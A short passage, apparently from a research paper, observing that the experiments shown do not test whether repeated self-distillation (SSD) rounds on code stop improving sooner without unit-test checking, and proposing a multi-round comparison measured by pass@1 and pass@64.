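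None of these experiments compares repeated rounds of training with and without checking, so they cannot show that gains stop sooner without it. A direct test would run SSD for several rounds, once with unit tests and once without, using the same problems and the same number of samples per problem. Measuring pass@1 and pass@64 after every round would also show whether any continuing gain came with a loss of solutions the original model could already find.
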